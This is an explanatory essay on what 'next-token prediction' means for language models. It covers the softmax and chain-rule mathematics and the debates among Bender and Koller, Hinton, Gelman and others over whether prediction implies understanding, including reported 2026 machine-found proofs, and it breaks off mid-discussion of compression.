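# "Just next-token prediction" as a description of trained language models

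## What does it mean for a language model to predict the next token?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on an enormous amount of text. People often say that such a system is "just predicting the next word". Engineers use almost the same words with an exact mathematical meaning, and it is hard to judge the popular phrase without knowing that meaning.

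A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Most common English words are single tokens, while words in other languages are more often split into several. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German example. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it can read and write, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

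Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network's last layer produces raw scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the results add up to one. This gives probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

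That is one complete step, and it hasn't produced any text yet. To produce text, software around the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again on the longer input. After "all" is appended, the illustrative model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

Choosing a token from these probabilities is a separate step. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives dull and repetitive text, so most systems sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Developers can adjust how strongly the draw favors probable tokens with a setting called temperature, which divides the raw scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about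 large language models* that when people complain of bland, average-sounding chatbots, they often mistake the effects of settings like this one and of later training for what the model learned from text.

### The chain rule and the loss

Next-token probabilities are a way of writing down something larger. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the traditional definition of a language model, and next words do not appear in it: a language model is a probability distribution over finite strings, that is, over whole texts. The link between whole texts and next tokens is the chain rule of probability:

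P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) work through a two-word text, "The best". If "The" has probability 0.04 as the first token, "best" has 0.13 after "The", and the end marker has 0.22 after "The best", the whole text has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22, or 0.001144.

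*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can model the probabilities of whole texts directly, because there are too many texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens. Language models therefore use the chain rule, which lets them score 50,000 tokens twenty times instead.

Developers use the same probabilities to train the model on existing text. They give it the text up to some point and look at the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. The cross-entropy loss at that point is minus the logarithm of this probability. If the text continues with "all", to which the toy model gave 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", which got 0.08, the loss is about 2.53. A model that gave all four words equal probability would have a loss of about 1.39 whichever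 came next, and one that gave the correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For this loss, the push on each raw score equals the difference between the model's probability for that token and the correct probability. The score of "all" gets an upward push of 0.56, and the other three get downward pushes of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight in the network affected the loss, and the training procedure changes every weight slightly. It repeats this process at trillions of positions.

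If the text continues "all the", the two losses are 0.82 and 0.26. Their sum, 1.08, is minus the logarithm of 0.44 × 0.77, the probability of the two-word continuation. Likewise, the sum of a document's token losses is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document. Lowering the total loss on a document is therefore the same as raising the model's probability for that document, so training applies to sentences and arguments as well as single words.

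In training, the model always receives the true text so far, even where it would have guessed something else, whereas in use it receives its own earlier output. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, object that people call both procedures "next-token prediction" and then attribute the faults of one to the other.

### Base models and assistants

A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model's output is "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", a plausible next line if the prompt comes from a list of exercises. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports typing "who was the president in 1880"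 into GPT-2, a small and old base model. It continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire, rather than naming Rutherford B. Hayes. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which covers all the later training and works partly by example answers and partly by reward. The reward-based part makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not anyone wrote them, so "predict" becomes a less straightforward description of what the model does.

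### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls Claude a next-token predictor might mean that it outputs a probability distribution over tokens at each step, that its developers trained it to predict text, or that its internal computation amounts to working out which words tend to follow which. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

The comments under Piper's column show how easily people confuse claims about a model's training, its output and its internal workings. Piper wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "are not, in fact, simply next-token predictors", because text prediction is only the first stage of their training. A reader answered that models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that the later stages merely shift the probabilities. Both are right, since Piper is describing the training and the reader is describing the output. But the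 reader also called the feeling of talking to a mind an illusion that AI companies pay to maintain. That is a claim about what happens inside the model, and neither the output format nor the training history establishes it.

The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the same exchange in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He objects that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with how that system works. Lin similarly argues that the next-token description is accurate as an account of the mechanism but misleads when people treat it as a complete account.

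Simple cases show that one of the three claims can be true while another is false. An untrained network with random weights already outputs a distribution over next tokens. All three claims are true of an n-gram model, an old kind of language model that counts how often each word follows the previous few words in a body of text and turns the counts into probabilities. Its output is a next-word distribution, the counts come from text, and it contains nothing except the counts. I suspect that many people who use the phrase dismissively have something like an n-gram model in mind.

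For a large neural network, of the three claims, only the one about what happens inside the network is seriously disputed. If any computation that ends in a prediction counts as "predicting", the claim is true but only repeats the claim about output. If "predicting" means relying only on which words tend to appear together, the claim could be false, and researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to find out.

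### Why the output format rules out no kind of author

We can't conclude from a model's token-by-token output alone that there was no idea behind the text. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, including the distribution of texts that people write to express ideas.

Suppose a typist sends "see you soon" 60% of the time, "see you" 20% of the time, and "call me" 20% of the time, and always chooses the whole message before she starts typing. Next-token probabilities can still describe her output exactly. The first word is "see" with probability 0.8 and "call" with probability 0.2. "You" always follows "see". After "see you", the next word is "soon" with probability 0.75, and the message ends with probability 0.25. The probability of "see you soon" is therefore 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.6, which matches how often she sends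 it. A machine that sampled from these probabilities would send the same messages in the same proportions, and nobody who had only the probabilities could tell that the typist chose each message in advance.

The probabilities of any author's complete texts can be expressed as next-token probabilities. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* gives a short proof. For any opening stretch of text, add up the probabilities of all the complete texts that begin with it, and call the sum the weight of that opening. The probability of a next token is the weight of the opening with that token added, divided by the weight of the opening without it. The probability of stopping is the probability of the text exactly as it stands, divided by its weight. When these fractions are multiplied along a text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, until only the probability of the whole text remains. The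 proof doesn't depend on where the texts came from, so it applies equally to a novelist with a detailed outline, a committee, and a calculator that prints its answers.

The rule holds even if a person writing a particular letter has no probabilities, only a letter to write. Every next-token probability is then zero or one.

People served as next-symbol predictors before any computer did the job well. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with a correction after each mistake. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69 per cent. Shannon wrote of "a machine or person guessing in the best way" and had no need to distinguish them, because the mathematics of the guesses is the same for both. He also had the subject guess backwards, from later letters to earlier ones. The subject found this much harder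 but scored nearly as well, with 66 correct first guesses out of 101 against 70 going forwards. The chain rule also works in reverse, so one can write the probability of any novel as a product of each word's probability given the words after it. This does not imply that the novelist wrote the words in that order.

Such a table can be computed for at least some authors who work on whole texts at once. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), for example, starts from a procedure that turns a string of random bits into a complete text, and constructs an efficient next-token model with exactly the same output distribution. The construction computes each next-token probability by looking ahead over the distribution of complete outputs.

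A better objection is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 0.01 probability of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is above 86 per cent, and a model that cannot revise its output cannot correct it. The same would be true of a typist with no backspace key. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but deny that it reveals much about planning. A system may have learned a good plan but make mistakes in carrying it out, and software that checks the output and backtracks could fix them. The calculation also assumes that exactly one text is correct, which is rarely true of writing.

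The next-token format excludes little. The output must be a sequence of items from a fixed list, but the list can include actions as well as text. Jurafsky and Martin describe agents, which are models that operate other programs, as models with actions such as a web search added to the tokens they can produce. A real network also has limited computing power for each token, so it can't produce every possible table of next-token probabilities. And the chain rule guarantees only that a suitable next-token predictor exists, not that training will find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a simple path-finding puzzle that is easy to solve by working back from the goal, but standard next-token training failed on it.

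## What do people mean when they say a model is "just" predicting words?

The most careful argument for the dismissive reading has nothing to do with output formats. It concerns what a learner could ever get from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller are linguists, and NLU is short for natural language understanding.)

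Their argument depends on how they define the terms. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Behind a piece of language there is normally a communicative intent, something the speaker wants to achieve by it: to pass on a fact, to get a window opened, or just to be friendly. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the two:

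M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller use E for the set of expressions, I for the set of communicative intents, and M for the set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. An intent is always about something outside language, but that can be something non-physical, such as a bank account, a file system or a purely imaginary world. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contains many expressions from E but no intents from I.

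### The octopus

They illustrate the problem with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and talk over a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English at first but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Imitating B works for small talk. One day A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Later a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't help, and A would then discover the fraud if she survived.

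The catapult episode is more interesting because A accepts the reply. People who write English sentences nearly always mean something by them, so A works out what B would have meant and credits O with it. On Bender and Koller's account, A supplies all the meaning in the exchange. Much cruder programs have had the same effect on people. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist using simple rules. Given "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" People grew attached to it anyway. The deflationary position's best argument is that if readers find meaning in text whether or not there was any behind it, fluent text is weak evidence of understanding.

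Bender and Koller also gave the bear example to GPT-2, an early base model. One of its five answers was to punch the bear and run to the store, and another was the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". When they gave it "Three plus five equals", none of the five completions was eight. They thought this sum would be beyond "any pure LM".

They were wrong about the sum, because larger models trained only to predict text soon added numbers correctly. The blogger Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, points out that text-only models can also explain how to build a catapult. Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone, which worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer put the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, with the laptop on top.

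Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that a learner with enough text might learn to respond appropriately. They replied that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorize infinitely many responses. But a learner without understanding could also pick up general rules and apply them to sentences it has never seen, as any system must do to add unfamiliar numbers.

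Their claim about reference still holds. If O were shown a coconut and a mango, it couldn't tell which was which. A model that has only ever received text couldn't either, because it has no way of seeing them. Gyges similarly concedes that language models have no hands.

Success at a task might not count against Bender and Koller's argument. They discuss programs that learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired examples. They admit that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their thesis, or else would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because that second answer is always available, it is hard to refute the argument by pointing to what models do, or to use the argument to predict what they will fail to do.

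Gyges calls the whole argument circular because, if meaning is defined as a link to something outside language and the training data is all language, the conclusion follows no matter how models turn out. This is a little unfair, since the definition only fixes what a learner must end up with, and learners often work out more than they were given. Someone who reads a few hundred letters between strangers can usually work out who is married to whom, even if nobody mentions it. So Bender and Koller need a further claim, that text carries too little information about intents for a learner to reconstruct them. They do assert this, but it is an empirical claim that could be false. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is false, because in his view predicting text well requires understanding it.

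### The stochastic parrot

The more famous phrase came a year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper is about the risks of building ever larger language models. The passage people remember, which Bender (2026) reprints in *Stochastic Parrots*, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

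"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that generated text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine isn't able to do so. This is a reasonable argument about intent but a much weaker one about a model of the world, since the training data alone can't show whether a network has built one.

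Bender wrote the May 2026 post because the phrase "stochastic parrot" had long since spread well beyond the paper. She objects to people who report her as saying that a model is "just" a stochastic parrot. "Just" places a thing on a scale, as in "she is just 5 feet tall", so those people also attribute a ranking to her. She also doesn't say that "AI" is a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a name for any technology. "Stochastic" means that the system remixes its training text rather than merely copying it. She calls the phrase a description, not a hypothesis. She allows that models trained on both images and text may meet her definition of understanding, though only "in an extremely thin way".

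An n-gram model can write sentences nobody has written before by remixing its training text. Writing new sentences therefore doesn't show that a model isn't a parrot, although people often argue that it does.

It is less clear that the phrase is only a description. Bender also says that language models closely model which bits of words tend to occur together. That is a reasonable account of their output, but it is a guess about the computation behind it. In a footnote to her encyclopedia article, she offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason: the system models the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it mistake this for reasoning. These are alternatives only if a system can't reason its way to a likely next word. But the likely next line of a correct proof is often one that a person would have to reason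 to find.

Her co-author Mitchell (2026) writes in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* that the framing had a narrower purpose, which was to name a bad inference from fluent language to intelligence. That inference is bad, and the warning is consistent with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's advice to be careful with words such as "knows". But the warning doesn't support the opposite inference, from next-token prediction to a lack of intelligence.

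Some critics also now apply the phrase to fewer kinds of systems. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* moves from the parrot metaphor to "stochastic flocks" when describing agentic systems, such as the groups of agents that work together in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

### Does reward supply the missing link?

Bender and Koller restricted their thesis to systems trained only on strings. They allowed that a learner could conceivably get meaning from text paired with something else, such as photographs or records of conversations marked for whether the exchange succeeded, to the extent that the pairing reflects what speakers intend. They also conceded that public collections of Java code include unit tests, which are short programs that specify what another program should output for a given input. A learner equipped to interpret those tests would, they wrote, have "partial grounding".

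Gyges argues that reinforcement learning now provides this kind of grounding on a very large scale. Developers reward models for writing code that passes its tests, producing proofs that a proof checker accepts, answering exam questions correctly, and giving responses that human raters like. Gyges concludes that such models meet Bender and Koller's own criterion for having access to meaning.

For programming languages, the reply works almost perfectly. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model writes a program to reverse a list, and the training software runs it on 1, 2, 3 and gets 2, 1, 3. The model earns no reward, however typical the code looks, because the program produced the wrong output. Training then shifts the model's probabilities accordingly. The developers' software also interprets the tests by running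 them.

Proofs are a harder case. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which it applies to symbols regardless of what they are about. Bender and Koller refuse to count a link between sentences and a deeper level of syntax as meaning, and a skeptic could say that a proof checker provides nothing more. But Bender and Koller also accept intents about abstract worlds, and they want the conventional meaning of a sentence to come with an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether the sentence is true. If the rules and axioms are sound, a proof checker is such a test for mathematics. So reward from proofs meets the definition provided that mathematical objects count as something outside language, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether they do.

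The link is incomplete for everyday English. A rater's approval carries some information about whether an answer did what the person wanted, much like the success marks on conversations that Bender and Koller had in mind. But raters often give a single judgment on a whole answer, and running a model's code teaches it nothing about everyday things such as coconuts.

Gyges also concludes too much from the reply. If a model's training includes a link to the world, Bender and Koller's reason for thinking that it cannot learn meaning no longer applies, but it doesn't follow that the model has learned it. The remaining question is one of degree, and the 2020 definition is little help in answering it. M is a set of pairs, and a system might have mastered many of them or few. Bender and Koller offer no measure for deciding when a grasp of meaning is "extremely thin" and when it is thick enough to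 count.

### From a description to a limit

In the press, the phrase usually supports a claim about what models can't do. For example, Tyler Austin Harper's essay *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works* (The Atlantic, June 2025) calls language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next, and says they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. In the blog post *ai and the man behind the curtain*, a sympathetic reader admits that the statistical account is an oversimplification but says it captures the essential point.

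Bender and Koller's thesis covered one kind of training, but Harper's "will not" covers every language model anyone will ever build, however it is trained. According to Kelsey Piper's column in The Argument, he has also kept promoting the essay as a rebuttal to the prediction that AI will soon transform employment. The octopus thought experiment can't support such broad conclusions. If accurate translation doesn't require understanding, for example, a program can take translators' work without understanding anything it translates.

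Piper calls essays like Harper's "highbrow misinformation", a term she takes from Joseph Heath for claims that are rarely false as worded but still mislead people. One of her own arguments doesn't quite work. She asks how a machine that could only produce the likeliest next token would write surprising, unpredictable sentences on request, as chatbots do. But once someone has asked for odd text, odd text is likely to come next. Her example is still useful against readers who take "likely" to mean "common in print". Her argument is stronger against people who define intelligence as consciousness and are sure that machines have none. She asks why they bring up token prediction if that is their real argument.

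Another version of the press argument relies on how short the code is. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* dismisses the idea that nobody really understands language models, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of Python. But someone can understand all of that code, which trains and runs a network, without knowing what the billions of weights in a large model compute after training. Those weights determine whether a network can add, for example.

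Academic writers also infer limits from the mechanism, and sometimes these limits can be tested. According to *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, the tasks beyond language models include creative solutions for which nobody has yet built a pattern or template. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make a milder claim in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large models are best seen as a way for people to use information others have accumulated, like print or internet search, and that it is a mistake to view them primarily as intelligent agents.

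### A proof that was not in the training data

Mathematics is a good place to test such limits because a proof can be new and a computer can check it. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In December Anthropic posted another counterexample, which settles the invariant subspace problem.

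A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator sends at least one line through the origin into itself, which lets mathematicians break complicated operators into simpler pieces. The problem is whether something similar is true in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting closest to ordinary geometry: must every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space send some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself?

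*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no nontrivial invariant subspace on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, but the problem remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a positive answer for Hilbert spaces, then withdrew their paper after a gap came to light within days. Enflo also announced a positive answer in 2023.

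The answer is no. An internal research version of Claude found the proof on November 14, 2026, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. The five-page paper constructs an operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, built from larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and derives a contradiction from the assumption that the limit has an invariant subspace. Anthropic also posted a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild of that version passed three separate proof checkers.

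No earlier text contained this proof, and the latest announcements about Hilbert space had suggested the opposite result. On November 5, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but more modest question. Someone who believes in the template limit could call that construction a template. OpenAI had kept the building blocks of its operator apart with projections that commute with the operator, whereas Claude coupled copies of a single block through small perturbations. Mathematicians often adapt one another's constructions in this way. If that counts as following a template, the supposed limit excludes very little of mathematics.

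The proof also answers the octopus story's main argument, which relies on a generous listener. A read meaning into O's messages, and people may well do the same with a chatbot's essay. But a proof checker rejects a step that doesn't follow, however well it is phrased. Bender makes a related complaint in the encyclopedia footnote, that claims about what models can do are extrapolated from finite sets of test questions. That is a fair worry about benchmarks, but a single valid counterexample disproves a universal claim without any extrapolation.

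Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run of about eleven days in August 2026 in which Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which had already been proved. This bears on the worry that small errors pile up token by token. A complete Lean proof can't contain a faulty step, so Claude's mistakes did not build up and make this run fail.

These results refute the claim that a system that writes by predicting tokens can only restate or lightly rearrange what people have already worked out. They don't refute Bender's description, read literally, since Claude still produced its proofs one token at a time. They also don't affect the 2020 thesis, which concerned systems trained only on text prediction, because Claude has had a good deal of other training. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, takes a consistent position in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.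 She accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems, but denies that this makes their understanding of language like ours.

The Lean proof contains a small example of the gap between form and meaning. A checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement expresses the question mathematicians had been asking. Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Go Check Yourself therefore unfolded the definitions and confirmed that they describe the Hilbert space problem, not the Banach space problem that Enflo and Read had already solved.

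A proof is equally valid whether or not its author felt anything while finding it. Someone who is certain that Claude feels nothing can accept every mathematical result of 2026 without changing their mind, but they can't use that belief to predict which theorem Claude will fail to prove.

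## Does predicting text well require understanding it?

Geoffrey Hinton has no quarrel with the word "autocomplete". He objects to the assumption that completing text well is a shallow task. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, records the argument as Hinton made it in his kitchen. To be really good at predicting the next word, Hinton said, you have to understand what people are saying, so training a network to predict really well forces it to understand. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reports a longer version from Hinton's talk that August at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. Put together, the two versions come to this:

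1. Old autocomplete programs stored strings of words and suggested whichever word had most often come next.
2. Neural language models store no strings. They turn each word into features, let the features of the words in the context interact, and use the result to predict the features of the next word.
3. The only way to predict the next word really well is to understand what people are saying.
4. Large language models predict the next word really well.
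5. So large language models understand what people are saying.

The last three lines are a complete argument without the first two. The contrast with old autocomplete belongs to a separate argument, which Hinton completed at Ai4 when he said of the process that uses features, "that is understanding". That argument attributes understanding to a network because of how it works, even if it predicts badly, whereas the kitchen version infers understanding from good predictions, whatever process produces them. A network could meet one criterion without the other, and most of the objections below apply to only one of the arguments.

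Hinton illustrates old autocomplete with the phrase "fish and", for which a program looks up the most common continuation and suggests "chips". He calls it nonsense to say that modern models store text and paste it together. He is right about the design, since a network contains weights and no table of sentences. But networks do retain some passages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of pieces of its training text word for word.

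Cases where recall can't help much are therefore more interesting. Rothman reports one that astonished Hinton. Hinton had thought of answering an email from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. ChatGPT replied that the sentence implied Fox was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the sentence also implied Fox was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. ChatGPT needed the hint, but it's hard to see what stored text the second answer could have come from.

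### The family-relations network

Hinton traces today's models back to a network he built in 1985, which had about 1,000 weights and learned from 100 examples. He described it in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). He drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Using 12 relations, such as father and niece, he wrote every fact in the trees as a three-item string like "Colin, father, James", for a total of 104 strings. The network received the first two items and had to predict the third.

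Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Colin as English, young, or related to James. Hinton explains in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that all you can tell about two bare symbols is whether they are the same. But the signal for each person then had to pass through a layer of only six units, too few to give each person a separate unit, and this favored descriptions that several people shared. When Hinton examined the trained network, he found that one of the six units separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the person's generation, and another the branch of the family.

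With features like these, prediction takes only a small calculation. Colin's features place him in the youngest English generation. "Father" shifts the answer up one generation and keeps the nationality the same. The branch of the family then narrows the choice to James.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the strings and held back four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. Random guessing would be right one time in 24, and a program that only looked up stored strings would have had no entry for the four.

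The features the network learned are more important than its results on a test of only four questions. The training data didn't label people by nationality or generation, but the network came to represent both because they helped it predict. This shows that prediction can produce such features, but not that it must, because Hinton had chosen a world with a very regular structure and a layer too narrow for easy memorization. A network with a wider layer might have memorized the 100 strings.

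Hinton says he meant the network as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as language technology. Psychologists had held that a word's meaning is a set of features, so "lion" and "tiger" are close in meaning because both animals are large, carnivorous and feline. Others, including researchers in symbolic AI, held that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Hinton's network learns each word's features from its relations to other words, so both theories can be true.

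If turning words into interacting features is understanding, then a network with 1,000 weights understood a little about families. Hinton can accept this because he thinks people understand language in much the same way. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has to reject his definition, which leaves the argument from good prediction to consider.

### Is understanding the only way?

Hinton's phrase "the only way" implies the very strong claim that good prediction *requires* understanding. A weaker claim is that training for prediction *tends to produce* understanding, because understanding is an efficient way to reduce the loss. The weakest claim is that being a next-token predictor is *compatible with* understanding. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) defends only this last claim. It treats next-token prediction as a method of acquiring a language,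 which implies nothing about what the learner can do with the language afterwards. The paper adds that its argument doesn't show that current models have any particular mental abilities.

The answer also depends a lot on what "understand" means. Bender and Koller's definition requires a system to recover what a speaker wants to achieve, and O the octopus predicted small talk well without doing so. Hinton's argument is easier to test with a more modest definition, under which a system understands a story if it keeps track of who did what, to whom and why, and if its predictions change correctly when those facts change.

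Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In his example, a model is given a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the model has to predict the name. The neighboring words don't help, because any suspect's name would fit the sentence.

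A model could still get the name right without following the clues. If the novel is famous, the model has probably been trained on reviews that give away the ending. If it isn't, the model can rely on genre conventions, such as the culprit seldom being the first person the police arrest. A fairer test would use an unpublished story, change one clue so that it incriminates someone else, and check whether the model's probabilities shift to the new culprit. A model that relied on genre conventions would predict the same name for both versions.

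The example also shows how little one piece of understanding can affect the loss. Suppose there are six suspects. A model that can't identify the culprit gives each suspect a probability of one sixth, for a loss of 1.79 at that token. A model that can identify the culprit gives the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is less than 0.00002 per token. Following the plot also helps predict other tokens, such as those that depend on who will lie to whom, so the full reduction in loss is larger. Even so, a model could have an excellent average loss without ever solving a mystery. Hinton's claim is much more plausible about predicting the hard tokens than about achieving a low average loss.

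To predict some tokens correctly, a model has to work out the answer. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A model that hasn't memorized the answer must in effect factor the number, whereas the person who wrote the sentence could pick two primes, multiply them, and then write the product first. Predicting a text can therefore be harder than writing it, which makes "mere imitation" an odd name for the task. Models fail at factoring once the numbers get big enough, assuming that factoring is as hard as mathematicians believe.

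A simple factoring program would also get the answer, and few people would say it understood anything. The example shows that predicting a word very well requires computing whatever that word depends on. This is a weaker claim than Hinton's, but the two are close when the next word depends on what one character believes about another.

### Gelman's meetings

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) disagrees with Hinton about how people think. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, he writes that he does a lot of autocomplete himself. When someone describes a problem in a research meeting, it reminds him of an older one, and he responds with a story or a stock suggestion about multilevel models. These answers are often useful, but occasionally he gets stuck or has a new thought, and then he has to "flip the switch" and reason carefully. He finds that the two activities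 feel different and produce different results. He suspects that Hinton may be so consistently focused that he doesn't recognize the shallow kind of thinking, and so gives chatbots credit for something they aren't doing.

If Gelman is right, much competent talk comes from association, so competent talk is weak evidence of anything deeper. One of his readers goes further and asks how Hinton knows that understanding is the *only* way to predict text well. You could equally assume that ChatGPT doesn't understand and conclude, from how good it is at autocomplete, that there must be another way. The reader is right that Hinton's argument depends entirely on the premise that understanding is required, and Hinton offers little support for that premise in the interview.

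But Gelman's evidence is an expert's introspection. His quick answer about multilevel models is good because he once worked hard to understand them. Another commenter, who works on natural language processing, cites Herbert Simon's theory that people turn slow chains of reasoning into fast associations. On that theory, shallow talk can result from earlier understanding even when the speaker isn't using any at that moment.

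Replying is also different from predicting. In a meeting, any of a hundred stories might do as a reply, but a really good predictor has to give high probability to the story Gelman actually tells, and to what he says after he has stopped to think. His objection therefore works well against inferring understanding from a chatbot's pleasant conversation, but less well against Hinton's claim about prediction. The same commenter makes the more basic point that to use pronouns correctly or give a sensible answer, a system has to keep a record of who did what to whom, which people usually call a model of the world.

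### The same predictions from different mechanisms

A more technical objection is that good predictions don't show how a system makes them. It starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.44 takes 1.2 bits and one with probability 0.08 takes 3.6. A model with lower loss can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file.

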